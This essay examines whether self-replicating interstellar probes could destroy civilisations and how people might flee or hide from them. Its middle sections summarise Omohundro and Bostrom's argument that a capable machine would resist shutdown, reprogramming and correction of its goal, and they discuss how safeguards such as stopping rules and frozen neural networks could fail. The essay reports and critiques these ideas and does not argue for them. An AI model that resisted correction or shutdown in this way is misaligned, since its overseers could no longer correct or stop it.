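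In the passage that Hanson quoted, the lasers fire at planets with signs of technology, while in Cooper's version any sign of life is enough. Earth would have been a target for much longer under Cooper's version, because its air has contained oxygen, a sign of life, for more than two billion years, while people have been sending out radio signals for little more than a century.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that a galaxy policed by such machines would be unstable. Now and then, some of them would try switching to rapid growth inside a region they seemed to control. Some attempts would fail, but once one had gone far enough, competing machines would have little chance of stopping it. Hanson was asking whether deadly probes could explain why we see no sign of aliens, but the growth he described would also threaten anyone living near the machines, since they would have a use for the planets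 too.

Someone might turn replicating machines on people out of spite or fear of future rivals. JordanStone thought the most likely motive was a wish to end suffering so vast, across a whole galaxy, that killing everyone would seem the lesser evil. This motive could appeal to patient and competent people, and the prospect of dying in the attack would not deter them. But it requires a galaxy already full of misery and someone convinced that nothing milder would help, and JordanStone gave no evidence for ranking it first.

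The number of people needed to cause a disaster may matter more than their motive. Schneier on Security's *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* argues that attack technology develops faster than defence, until a small group can destroy its species. People who mean to cause a disaster can test their machines, fix whatever fails and try again, so a deliberate attack is more likely to cause one than any single accident.

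### Would prudent civilisations refuse?

Wiley leaves malicious builders out of his discussion of runaway probes because neither side in the original debate had them in mind. That debate began when Tipler argued that other civilisations would have sent self-replicating probes here by now, so the absence of probes means that we are alone. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers' home world, or to escape every limit on their numbers and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. They argued that any wise civilisation would foresee this and never build them. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought that building the probes would be suicidal and that we would reach the same conclusion once we had the technology.

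Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations are not unified in purpose, as human history shows. Once the technology is good enough, a very small number of individuals could launch a fleet despite a ban. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, adds that such machines are too useful to expect civilisations to give them up. I find no good answer to this in the refusal argument, which works only if every capable group in every civilisation holds back. If Forgan is right, though, the danger remains and is arguably worse, because people who defy a ban are unlikely to be the most careful engineers.

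In the paper that Sagan and Newman attacked, Tipler had already conceded that probes might mutate. He pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for this, and could design the machine so that any faulty copy fails to work. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a number computed from the whole set of instructions, might be enough. The new machine recomputes this number from its own copy of the instructions and does not start if the two numbers differ. If the checksum is 256 binary digits long, a random change goes undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

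Ellery and Eiben report in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that human DNA picks up roughly one error per hundred million letters copied, while spacecraft engineers routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion. Engineers can lower the rate further by nesting one error-correcting code inside another, though this takes more memory. These codes add redundant digits that let the machine reconstruct a damaged message. The paper also discusses a design in which every possible mutation would stop the machine from copying itself, which is another form of Tipler's idea. Code with this property can occur in Avida, a computer world where small programs reproduce and mutate.

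Neither method removes the risk. A checksum is useless if a hardware fault makes the machine skip the check, and Ellery and Eiben concede that codes may only slow evolution. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes another option, the broadcast architecture, in which machines act on transmitted instructions and carry no blueprint, so they cannot pass on a damaged one. But whoever controlled the transmitter would control the machines, and the instructions would take thousands of years to arrive across a galaxy.

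Ellery's own proposal is a built-in counter that would limit how many generations of probes could be made. Human cells have a similar limit, because the ends of their chromosomes get shorter with each division, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. According to *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), when the count ran out, the device would degrade the computer's memory and a built-in virus would spoil the production of new neural networks. If each generation travelled 100 light-years, a limit of 50 generations would keep the probes within 5,000 light-years of home. It would do less to limit their numbers, because 50 doublings produce about 10¹⁵ machines, or ten thousand for every star in the galaxy.

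Ellery also found that counters can fail in the way they do in cancer. Between 85 and 90% of human tumours make an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome ends, so their cells never run out of divisions. Most faults leave a replicator with fewer descendants, but a broken counter leaves it with more, because it keeps copying itself after the others have stopped.

### Is a galaxy of probes safer than a human body?

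Wiley uses cancer to argue that Sagan and Newman exaggerated the danger. Filling the galaxy takes about one copy per star, or 10¹¹ copies. The cells in a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never have a malignant tumour. Wiley infers that the risk of a runaway probe, even without engineering to reduce it, should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer.

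The division is right, but the conclusion depends on the chance that a single copy runs away. If that chance is $p$ and the probes make $R$ copies, the expected number of runaways is $pR$. Wiley assumes that $p$ is no greater for a probe than for a cell. In rich countries roughly two people in five get cancer at some point, or about half a cancer per 10¹⁶ cell divisions, so $p$ for a cell is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If $p$ were the same for a probe, the chance of a runaway in one mission would be about 5 in a million. If one probe copy in a billion ran away, the same mission would produce about 100 runaways.

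Nobody can measure $p$ for a machine that does not exist. Wiley expects engineers to do far better than evolution, and they already do at copying data. But cells had billions of years to evolve their defences, and a cancer usually needs several mutations to get past them. The first probes might have only the safeguards their builders thought of.

Wiley also counts only one mission, though elsewhere in the same paper he estimates how many probes should have reached each star by now if civilisations are common. He assumes that there are between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ societies, including colonies, and that at least a tenth of them send probes. Each of those societies launches between one and ten missions, and each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the galaxy. This gives between 100 and 10¹¹ probes per star. The count may also need to be higher because, judging by Ellery's lunar plan, a probe might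 have to build a large industry of self-copying modules at every stop. The table applies a cell's failure rate to each case.

| Case | Copies made | Expected runaways |
|---|---|---|
| One mission, one copy per star | 10¹¹ | 0.000005 |
| Wiley's lowest estimate of all missions | 10¹³ | 0.0005 |
| One mission, 1.5 million modules per star | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 |
| Wiley's highest estimate of all missions | 10²² | 500,000 |

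Wiley calls his result absurd because we see no such crowd of probes. But Sagan and Newman were defending a galaxy with many civilisations, so it is fair to test their argument with numbers of that kind. The comparison with cancer is much less reassuring for a crowded galaxy than for a single careful mission.

Unlike a tumour, which normally dies with its host, a runaway probe could spread from star to star and harm people who had nothing to do with building it. Not every runaway would get that far, and some researchers expect mutant probes to prey on other probes.

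### Errors that break the machine

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sagan and Newman. He thinks errors would accumulate until the probes stopped working, so each civilisation would be surrounded by only a small sphere of probes.

He takes the idea from biology. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so they build parts of new ribosomes. A slightly faulty ribosome makes slightly faulty parts, and the next generation may be worse. Models from the 1970s showed that below a critical accuracy, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

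A simple rule shows why there is a threshold. Let $e_n$ be the error in generation $n$. Suppose that each new machine inherits a fraction $a$ of its parent's error and adds a fresh error $b$:

$$e_{n+1} = a e_n + b$$

The error approaches $b/(1-a)$ if $a$ is less than 1, and grows without limit if $a$ is 1 or more. For example, if $a = 0.5$ and the fresh error $b$ is 1%, the total error never exceeds 2% in a line that starts without error.

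Kowald's own model covers only the declining case. The probe's working quality after $n$ generations is $S(n) = q^n$, where $q$ is less than 1, and the time it needs to build a copy is

$$T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n) - S_d}$$

Here $S_d$ is the quality at which copying stops, and $k$ sets the overall speed. He assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality, that copying stops at 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. The stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000, and they never get past 225 light-years.

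That limit depends heavily on the assumed loss. Copying stops after about $\ln S_d / \ln q$ generations, which gives the following distances.

| Quality lost per generation | Generations | Reach with 5-light-year hops | Reach with 100-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light-years | 4,500 light-years |
| 1% | 229 | 1,150 light-years | 23,000 light-years |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light-years | 230,000 light-years |

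The probes would cross the galaxy in Barlow's 100-light-year hops if each generation lost less than about 0.23%. Kowald calls his equations a toy model and accepts that engineers could build a probe that never declines, but he disputes that anyone would want to build one.

Kowald's argument for this is economic. Builders have limited resources and limited lives, perhaps a few thousand years at most even if they abolish ageing. Distant stars are less useful to them, and probes sent there report back too late. They therefore want probes that copy themselves quickly. Very low copying accuracy slows this process because the machinery works badly, and very high accuracy slows it because the probe must carry more inspection equipment and reject more parts. He places the fastest design between these extremes, at an accuracy too low to prevent an error catastrophe.

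He draws that curve without measurements, so he is guessing that its lowest point falls below the threshold. The economic argument has the same weakness as the refusal argument, because it works only if every builder is impatient. Someone who wanted to sterilise the galaxy would have a reason to pay for durability. The model also treats all probes of one generation alike, but some would be better made than others. The better ones would copy themselves sooner and leave more descendants, which could slow or stop the decline.

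Error-correcting codes alone do not solve Kowald's problem, because the decline he describes can happen without any bit changing in the probe's computers. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) distinguishes digital errors, which are discrete changes that a code can reverse, from physical errors, which are often gradual, such as a dimension that drifts or a metal that becomes less pure. Correcting physical errors requires measurement, feedback and testing, and the machine has to make its own measuring instruments.

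However, the instruments need not inherit errors from the previous generation. A copy of a worn ruler will also be wrong, but a machine can instead measure length by the wavelength of light that a particular atom emits, which is the same in every generation and at every star. With accurate instructions and natural standards like this, a probe could correct most of the drift at each copy, and $a$ in the rule above would fall below 1. I see no physical reason why a well-designed probe should suffer Kowald's breakdown, although a crude one might.

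Even if he is right, the breakdown protects only people who live far away, because the builders live at the centre of the sphere, where the probes are newest and work best. Safeguards could also wear out before the copying machinery does, leaving the probes dangerous for some generations before they fail.

### When the goal is the problem

A probe can also be dangerous without malfunctioning. In letters to *Physics Today* in 1982, summarised by Science Frontiers, correspondents warned that replicating machines would be ravenous consumers of energy and materials and might turn on people as unnecessary competitors. One correspondent remarked that humans were themselves self-reproducing, energy-hungry machines with a taste for exploring, and had already invaded the Earth.

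The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the general argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. Most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and a machine that has been switched off or reprogrammed can achieve almost none of them. A machine that plans well enough would therefore tend to acquire resources and resist interference, whatever its final goal. For example, a machine built to map the galaxy as precisely as possible could use more material to build larger telescopes, and it would have reason to act against people who might shut it down, even if it did not hate them.

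Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves nine others open. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome is among the nine in 90% of cases, and the machine then does better by staying on. The random ranking is the weakest point in the argument, because nobody chooses a machine's goals at random. Builders can choose goals that include stopping when told to, and test whether the machine has them. Barlow's probes, for example, need regular permission from Earth to continue. Whether a capable planner would follow such a rule or look for a way round it depends on how its builders implemented the rule, and cannot be predicted from the general argument.

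Another objection is that some goals are easy to satisfy. A probe that has to survey one system and launch ten copies has little use for more metal than that takes. A machine with fixed instructions also may not plan in the way the argument requires. If narrow intelligence is enough for a probe, as Barlow thinks, the probe might never work out that people could interfere with it.

Inhabited planets are also a poor source of material at first. Asteroids and small moons are easier to mine and launch from, and nobody defends them. But a machine without a stopping rule would use them up. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, enough for 52 doublings of Freitas's 500-ton machine if all of it were usable. At 500 years per doubling, that would take 26,000 years. Using up a mass equal to the Earth's would take only 11 more doublings, or 5,500 years. A self-replicating probe is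 designed to gather matter, so the danger to people depends largely on what makes it stop.

### When the changes are intended

Self-improvement undermines the safeguards against copying errors. A checksum rejects every difference between parent and offspring, so it would reject improvements too. A machine that redesigns itself must instead predict what each change will do and decide whether to accept it.

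Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that a capable machine would try to keep its goal through such changes. A successor with a different goal would not work towards the present one, so building it would be a mistake by the machine's current standards. This is reassuring only if the original goal was good, because a machine with a bad goal would have the same reason to resist correction.

A machine may also try to preserve its goal and fail, because it has to predict what a more capable successor will do in situations that neither has met. Even a small risk of failure adds up over many redesigns. If each redesign had a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. Raising that to 99% would require each redesign to be about 99.999% reliable. These figures assume that failures are independent and never repaired.

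Storing the goal in a protected file would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the file forbids the probe from taking material from inhabited worlds. The probe relies on its equipment and software to recognise inhabitants, and a redesign of either could change which worlds it counts as inhabited without altering the file. It might, for example, fail to recognise people who have moved underground or altered their bodies since the probe left home.

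Ellery and Eiben would avoid this by training the neural networks in advance and then fixing the connections, so that the machines can't learn after they leave the factory. This is awkward because analogue circuits come out slightly different each time and need some adjustment, and they warn that partial control can be worse than none because it creates an illusion of control. Preventing learning also means giving up self-improvement, which a builder in a hurry or in competition with others might be unwilling to do.

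Wiley instead expects an advanced probe to be intelligent enough to notice when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we cannot imagine brilliant and wise humans running amok across the galaxy, we should not expect it of such probes either. But human explorers would be very unlikely to keep the same aims for ten million years, however wise they were when they left. A probe would also judge its offspring by its own current goal, so if that goal had shifted, it would approve offspring that shared the new goal and might reject one that still had the original.

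## Could a fleeing population outrun the machines or hide from them?

People who learned that such machines were loose could try to leave. Suppose that refugees set out at a speed $u$, and that a pursuer leaves the same place $T$ years later at a higher speed $v$. By then the refugees are $uT$ ahead, and the pursuer closes the gap at $v - u$. It draws level after a time

$$t = \frac{uT}{v-u}$$

counted from its own launch, at a distance $vt$ from home.

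Refugees with a 100-year head start, travelling at half the speed of light (0.5c), are 50 light-years away when the pursuer sets out. A pursuer at 0.8c gains 0.3 light-years a year, so it catches them after 167 years, 133 light-years from home. If the refugees travel at 0.9c and the pursuer at 0.99c, the lead is 90 light-years and the pursuer gains only 0.09 light-years a year, so the chase lasts 1,000 years and ends 990 light-years from home. These times are measured at home. Time runs slower aboard a fast ship, so the refugees in the second chase experience only 479 years between departure and capture.

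| Refugees' speed | Pursuer's speed | Years from pursuer's launch to capture | Distance from home (light-years) | Years aboard the refugees' ship | Pursuer's speed as the refugees measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.8c | 14 | 11 | 114 | 0.76c |
| 0.5c | 0.8c | 167 | 133 | 231 | 0.5c |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 102 | 101 | 175 | 0.97c |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 1,000 | 990 | 479 | 0.83c |

Refugees travelling near the speed of light would take a long time to catch, because no pursuer can exceed it. With a 100-year head start, refugees at 0.99c stay ahead of any machine for at least 9,900 years, and those at 0.999c for about 100,000 years, long enough to cross the galaxy. A pursuer no faster than the refugees never catches them in flight.

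But most refugees want to arrive somewhere. If they stop at a distance $D$, the pursuer turns up after a further

$$T - D\left(\frac{1}{u} - \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

years. Refugees who fly to a star 100 light-years away at 0.5c, with a pursuer 100 years behind them at 0.8c, have 25 years there before it arrives. A pursuer at a hundredth of the speed of light would give them 9,900 years, which is longer than recorded history, but it would still arrive. Refugees who settle for good cannot escape a pursuer that keeps going, however slow it is.

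The refugees could move on before the pursuer arrived. Suppose they travel at 0.5c in hops of 10 light-years, and that both they and the pursuer stop for 50 years at each star to refuel. The stops cancel out, but the pursuer gains 7.5 years on every flight. When the refugees reach their seventh star, 70 light-years from home, they are only 47.5 years ahead, so the pursuer arrives before they can leave. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a model of Hanson's in which settlers use up each system's resources, leaving nothing for anyone behind them. Refugees would hardly have time for this, since stripping even one asteroid belt might take thousands of years. Even if they managed it, a pursuer carrying enough fuel could skip the stops.

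### How much warning people would get

The head start depends on how soon people find out. A settlement at distance $D$ could learn of an outbreak by radio, and machines travelling at speed $v$ would arrive $D/v - D/c$ years after the message. If the machines travelled at 0.8c, a settlement 10 light-years away would have two and a half years' warning. One 1,000 light-years away would have 250 years, but only about ten if the machines travelled at 0.99c. This assumes that somebody near the outbreak recognised the danger and lived long enough to report it.

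A fleeing population would have much better prospects against machines that spread from star to star without chasing anyone. If the machines travel in 10-light-year hops at 0.1c and pause for 100 years after each, their front advances at only 0.05c. A settlement 1,000 light-years ahead of the front would have 19,000 years of warning. Its people could outrun the front in ships no faster than the machines' own if they stopped less often, but they would eventually reach the edge of the galaxy. Machines that flew straight to the settlement at 0.1c would reduce the warning to 9,000 years, and a self-improving machine might develop faster ships in that time.

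### Why the machines may be faster

In *The end of the worlds*, Sandberg was unsure whether light replicators could always outrun larger beings, though the replicators have some clear advantages. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a self-copying ship with a human crew would weigh thousands of tonnes, while their small replicator would weigh 30 grams. Launching their 15-tonne probe, which is mostly fuel for braking, to 80% of the speed of light takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. The same energy would bring a 5,000-tonne ship to only 6%, even if it carried no braking fuel.

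People also need gentle acceleration. A fixed launcher that accelerated a ship to 0.8c at 1 g, the strength of Earth's gravity, would have to be about two-thirds of a light-year long. A launcher for a small solid machine that could withstand 100,000 times that acceleration would be about as long as the distance from the Sun to Mercury. Refugees would therefore need engines of their own, or a beam that could push them for more than a year.

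The fleeing population and the machines both have to slow down to stop, and the launch mass needed rises very steeply with speed. The figures below are Armstrong and Sandberg's launch masses divided by the mass of their replicator.

| Speed to brake from | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2.6 | 670 | 1 million |
| 0.8c | 6.9 | 450,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0.99c | 107 | 43 trillion | 10²⁹ |

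(Kilograms at launch for each kilogram that arrives.)

With fusion engines, a 5,000-tonne ship would weigh 3.4 million tonnes at launch to travel at 0.5c and 2.3 billion tonnes to travel at 0.8c. The 30-gram machine would weigh only about 14 tonnes at launch to travel at 0.8c. It is therefore quite plausible that the same technology would limit people to about 0.5c while letting machines travel at 0.8c, and a chase at those speeds ends after 133 light-years. Fission is of little use at the highest speeds, even for machines, because the 30-gram machine would need a launch mass greater than Jupiter's to stop from 0.99c.

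The machines' advantage depends on their being small. Freitas's 500-ton replicator is only about ten times lighter than the 5,000-tonne ship, and a builder with a large power supply could make up that difference. The refugees might also be able to use smaller vehicles. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain, and calculate that a gram of diamond could in theory hold all the world's data plus uncompressed copies of everyone in Britain. If people could live as software, which nobody has shown to be possible, refugees could travel in a vehicle as light as the machine chasing them. At equal speeds, any head start would keep them ahead.

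### What it costs to catch a ship

A pursuer that catches up with a ship must still match its speed to board it or land on it. In the 0.5c and 0.8c example, the pursuer reaches the refugees while moving at half the speed of light relative to them. To lose that speed using fusion, it must set out with 670 times its final mass, and it needs still more fuel if it is to stop at a star afterwards. In the faster chase, the relative speed is 0.83c, and matching speeds takes about a million times the final mass.

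A machine that only has to kill the refugees can ram their ship without slowing down. At a relative speed of half the speed of light, a 30-gram object carries about as much energy as 100 kilotons of TNT. Aiming is hard, because a ship that changes its sideways speed by one kilometre a second will be 32 million kilometres off its old course a year later. The pursuer has to track the ship and keep correcting its own course, and at that speed it covers the last million kilometres in about seven seconds.

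It could instead scatter a cloud of grains. At this speed, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about three tonnes of TNT. Less than a tonne of these grains would cover a disc 1,000 kilometres wide with one grain for every thousand square metres, roughly the frontal area of a large ship. If the pursuer knew the ship's position only to within a million kilometres, it would need a million times as much material. Refugees can also drop grains behind them for the pursuer to run into. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) suggests that people who have already settled could similarly surround their star systems with massive debris fields to destroy anything that arrives at close to the speed of light.

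Wiley doubts that such chases would happen. He argues that one probe could not easily catch another between stars, especially at a tenth of the speed of light, so they would meet only in solar systems. He was arguing against a theory about probes that prey on other probes, but his argument is also the most developed case that a spreading population could stay ahead of its hunters.

### Hunters that start behind

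Chyba and Hand (2005), as cited by Wiley, proposed that some replicating probes would mutate into predators. These would feed on the healthy probes instead of exploring, and perhaps a food web would develop in one corner of the galaxy. The original mission would then slow down or stop.

Wiley replied that predators on Earth succeed because they can catch their prey. Animals do not always run directly away from a common starting point or travel at top speed, and they stop to rest and eat. Exploring probes always head outwards as fast as they can. They do stop to build copies, but a hunter has to stop to copy itself too. A hunter that copied itself less often could overtake its prey, but only in one direction, because the prey are spread out in every direction.

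Suppose healthy probes have spread 1,000 light-years in every direction at an average of 0.05c when a hunter appears at the eastern edge, 2,000 light-years from the western front. If the hunter's descendants also advance at 0.05c, they stay 2,000 light-years, or 40,000 years, behind the western front until it reaches the edge of the galaxy.

East of the hunter, however, its descendants take over the stars, and healthy probes can no longer get past them. Wiley calls the unexplored region beyond the hunters a "predator shadow". If enough hunters arise all round the home world, their shadows join up and enclose the whole expansion. Wiley thought mutations would be too rare for this, and that other civilisations' probes would probably fill the gaps.

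His argument is less reassuring for refugees than for explorers. The galaxy has an edge, and he concedes that perfectly lethal hunters would eventually wipe out defenceless prey inside it. He also assumes that the hunters are no faster than their prey. If they advanced at 0.055c instead of 0.05c, they would close the 2,000-light-year gap in 400,000 years and catch the western front about 21,000 light-years from home. A machine that can redesign itself might well become 10% faster. People who want to raise families on planets also have the habits that Wiley says make animals easy to catch.

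### Would the hunters starve first?

Forgan simulated predator and prey probes in 2019 with a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals. Let $x$ be the number of prey probes in a star system and $y$ the number of hunters. Leaving out travel between stars, the numbers change as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right) - \beta xy$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y$$

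Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which prey copy themselves, and $K$ is the largest number of prey the system can support. The constant $\beta$ measures how readily hunters destroy prey, $\delta$ measures how much the hunters multiply as a result, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which hunters break down.

The number of hunters holds steady when $\delta x = \gamma$, so the number of prey settles at $\gamma/\delta$. In Forgan's single-star case, with $K$ set at 20,000, this is about 1,000. The hunters remove 95% of the prey that the system could support but do not wipe them out, because below 1,000 prey the hunters break down faster than they can replace themselves. If the prey multiplied faster, there would be more hunters in the long run but the same number of prey.

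He then placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life and connected them with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every star with the least total length. Both kinds of probe could migrate between stars. The outcomes depended on how the populations grew and moved, but many were stable, with fairly large numbers of prey. He concluded that hunters could not explain why we see no probes.

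If the prey were human settlements, a loss of 95% would be an appalling disaster but not necessarily the end of humanity. However, Chen and colleagues point out that populations in such models swing up and down and can become very small before they recover. A real population that fell below one individual would be extinct, so a stable average of 1,000 is reassuring only if the population never swings too far below it.

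Chen and colleagues also rejected the assumption that hunters eat nothing but prey. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a probe that preys on other probes can probably still build copies from asteroids, as its ancestors did. They changed the equations to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy - Bx$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y + Ay + Bx$$

The new constant $A$ is the rate at which hunters grow by using raw material, and $B$ is the rate at which mutation turns prey into hunters. They assumed $A$ is greater than $\gamma$, so that hunters multiply even without prey.

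Prey can increase only while there are fewer than $(\alpha - B)/\beta$ hunters. Hunters that can grow from raw material do not depend on prey, so they eventually pass that number, and the prey then decline ever faster until none are left. The prey still die out if $B$ is set to zero, so that the mutation happens only once. In the main example, hunters break down at a rate of 0.2 and grow from raw material at 0.95, so even without prey their numbers grow at a net rate of about 0.75 per unit of time. The hunters then spread through the galaxy about as fast as the original probes would have.

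This second model is more relevant to people because deadly probes would not live on their victims, so killing nearly everyone would not weaken the probes. But the model ignores limits on raw material. If a system could support at most $M$ hunters, the prey would survive as long as $\beta M$ was less than $\alpha - B$, meaning that they multiplied faster than $M$ hunters could find and kill them. People multiply slowly and machines may not, so people's best chance of meeting that condition is to make $\beta$ very small by being hard to find.

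### Hiding when few are left

Hanson noted that the last few prey usually survive because they are hard to find. But machines that feed on asteroids can keep searching forever, so scarcity alone only delays extinction. For humanity to survive, some people must be in places the machines cannot find or cannot reach.

Hanson's account of human history suggests how hiding places disappear. Distance protected foragers, because small groups lived far apart and were hard to locate. Farmers fled to mountains, jungles or the sea. Even so, people have often wiped out all their rivals in a region. Hanson fears cheap travel and surveillance, and he also expects our descendants to become general prey, who all rely on much the same resources and so attract a wide range of predators. People who stored what they value in many different ways would be less rewarding to rob, but this would not deter a machine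 whose goal was to take their atoms or kill them.

This worry is one reason Hanson took an interest in hidden refuges, where a small group could outlast a disaster that killed everyone else. Nick Beckstead had argued that building refuges would add little. In an engineered pandemic, for instance, he thought it would be hard to protect people much better than those who already live almost without outside contact. But such isolation protects people only from germs, not from anything that hunts for them. Hanson thought survival would depend on how small a viable group can be, how well it can hide, and how many groups try.

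A starship is easiest to notice when it leaves. A 5,000-tonne ship at 0.5c has 7 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy, more than a century of the world's present energy use, and a launcher that is 50% efficient would release the same amount as waste heat. Spreading the work over many decades would make it less conspicuous, but people fleeing an outbreak may not have that long. Anyone who sees the launch also learns which way the ship went.

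The coasting ship is much fainter, but it still gives off heat. A thousand people who each use 10 kilowatts, including light for growing food, give off 10 megawatts. From a light-year away, a telescope as wide as the Earth would collect up to a hundred million photons of this heat per second. We have no telescope near that size, but machines able to take planets apart could build one. Collisions with interstellar gas also heat the ship. If space contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a reasonable figure for the galaxy's disc, each square metre of the ship's front receives about 4 kilowatts of heating at 0.5c. A front of 1,000 square metres would add another 4 megawatts. A pursuer at 0.8c, with its front folded down to one square centimetre, would give off only about 4 watts from this heating, so with equally good telescopes it would detect the refugees long before they detected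 it.

Changing course unseen would help a little. For a ship with a fusion engine, gaining a sideways speed of 5% of the speed of light takes enough extra fuel to make it about 80% heavier at launch. It could then reach any of roughly 30 stars over the next 100 light-years. A single pursuer would probably guess wrong, but replicating machines could visit all 30. Sending many ships is more promising. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a mass exodus, assuming that a dominant power could not catch every probe escaping in every direction.

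Braking gives the ship away again, because the exhaust points towards the destination and lasts for months or years. If the 5,000-tonne ship brakes from 0.5c over one year, its fusion engine releases about 3 × 10¹⁶ watts, a fifth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A 30-gram machine braking the same way releases 200 megawatts. Armstrong and Sandberg think small probes would probably give off a characteristic pattern of radiation as they slowed, but so briefly that we would be lucky to notice it. Refugees could avoid most of the flare by braking with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the galaxy's magnetic field and gas. Braking this way takes longer, and nobody has built a magnetic sail for such speeds.

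Some might choose to drift between the stars permanently, which would take little fuel. Ten megawatts for 10,000 years is about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, which fusion could supply from ten tonnes of fuel, or thirty if two-thirds of the energy were wasted. A small comet could provide enough water and carbon. Keeping every machine and nutrient cycle working without outside supplies would be harder.

A refuge inside a comet would still have to get rid of its heat. If the comet were 10 kilometres wide and far from the Sun, 10 megawatts would warm its surface to about 27 degrees above absolute zero, while its neighbours stayed below 10. A machine with a good infrared telescope could pick it out without visiting the others. Hiding would be much harder if Stross is right that a self-sufficient habitat needs several million people. Five million people using 10 kilowatts each would warm a rocky body of that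 size to about 230 degrees above absolute zero, and an icy one would grow a tail of gas. A population small enough to hide might therefore be too small to sustain itself, unless automation greatly reduced the number of people needed.

### Leaving for good

Cosmic expansion offers a fleeing population one kind of safety that doesn't depend on hiding or winning every chase. The expansion is accelerating, so even a light signal sent today can never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls everything inside that distance the affectable universe. Its radius, measured in today's distances, shrinks by about one light-year every year, and about three galaxies a year become unreachable. In roughly 150 billion years, no signal will be able to cross from one group of galaxies to the next.

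Refugees could in principle go where nothing that left later could follow, but flying apart would not be enough. In the discussion of JordanStone's 2025 post, one commenter pointed out that two probes leaving home in opposite directions at 0.7c separate at 0.94c, because their speeds do not simply add. A signal from one can therefore still catch the other until the expansion of space parts them, which takes billions of years. The commenter was correcting another, who had supposed that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would be out of each other's reach. A further reply imagined the survivors of a disaster that spreads at light speed as a thin shell of people, always moving outwards around a growing dead zone.

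To get beyond the machines' reach for good, refugees have to end up further away than the machines can ever travel. Expansion gradually slows any ship relative to the galaxies around it, so its range falls short of light's by an amount that depends on its launch speed. Let $\Gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, which is 7.1 at 0.99c and 22 at 0.999c. Ord expects distances between galaxy groups eventually to double every 12 billion years, and for ships close to the speed of light this makes the shortfall about $17.3/\Gamma$ billion light-years. A later pursuer loses about one light-year of range for every year of delay. The refugees therefore escape if their head start, in billions of years, is greater than about

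$$17.3\left(\frac{1}{\Gamma_r} - \frac{1}{\Gamma_p}\right)$$

where $\Gamma_r$ belongs to the refugees and $\Gamma_p$ to the pursuer.

If the pursuer is no faster than the refugees, the expression is zero or negative and any head start is enough. But refugees at 0.99c would need a head start of about 1.7 billion years against a pursuer at 0.999c. With a head start of only 100 years against a pursuer at almost the speed of light, they would need a $\Gamma$ above 170 million. At that speed, the extremely thin gas between galaxies would deliver more than 300 trillion watts to each square metre of the ship, which no known material could survive. The machines would face the same problem, so the outcome would depend on small differences in the top speed each side could survive.

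Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a criminal or oppressed group might escape by travelling so close to the speed of light that, by the time the dominant power worked out its direction, nobody could catch it. The group would need only a few probes. Refugees heading for very distant galaxies could do without most of their braking fuel, because the expansion of the universe would have slowed them by the time they arrived. The dominant power's best response would be to send its own probes everywhere first, so that refugees would find machines already there when they reached a remote galaxy. The refugees would therefore have to leave before the machines began to spread between galaxies.

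Cosmic expansion will protect people only from dangers that start in distant galaxies. Loeb, in *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, points out that it will eventually carry those galaxies so far away that nothing that happens there, including reckless physics experiments, can affect ours. Machines there couldn't reach us either. But a replicator that starts in our own galaxy could fill it in millions of years, long before the 150 billion years have passed. Moving apart deliberately would be quicker, but it would take a lot of resources. JordanStone thinks that civilisations could separate by accelerating away from each other, at least on small scales, but that moving whole star systems would use up resources they could have used to live well.

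All of this depends on the acceleration continuing. Ord notes that the standard model of cosmology is well supported, but that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the acceleration faded away, the horizon might disappear, and then no distance would be permanently safe. Sandberg wrote in *The end of the worlds* that refugees who left early enough might use the horizon to outrun the machines, but that by his and his colleagues' calculations "the margins look very slim".

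## If machines destroy civilisations, why do we not see the machines?

If people could one day release machines that fill a galaxy, other civilisations could have done so long ago. Sandberg remarked in *The end of the worlds* that such machines are an awkward explanation for why we detect no other civilisations, because "now the machines are the aliens". Machines that had killed their makers would still build and broadcast, so the Fermi question becomes why we see no sign of the machines.

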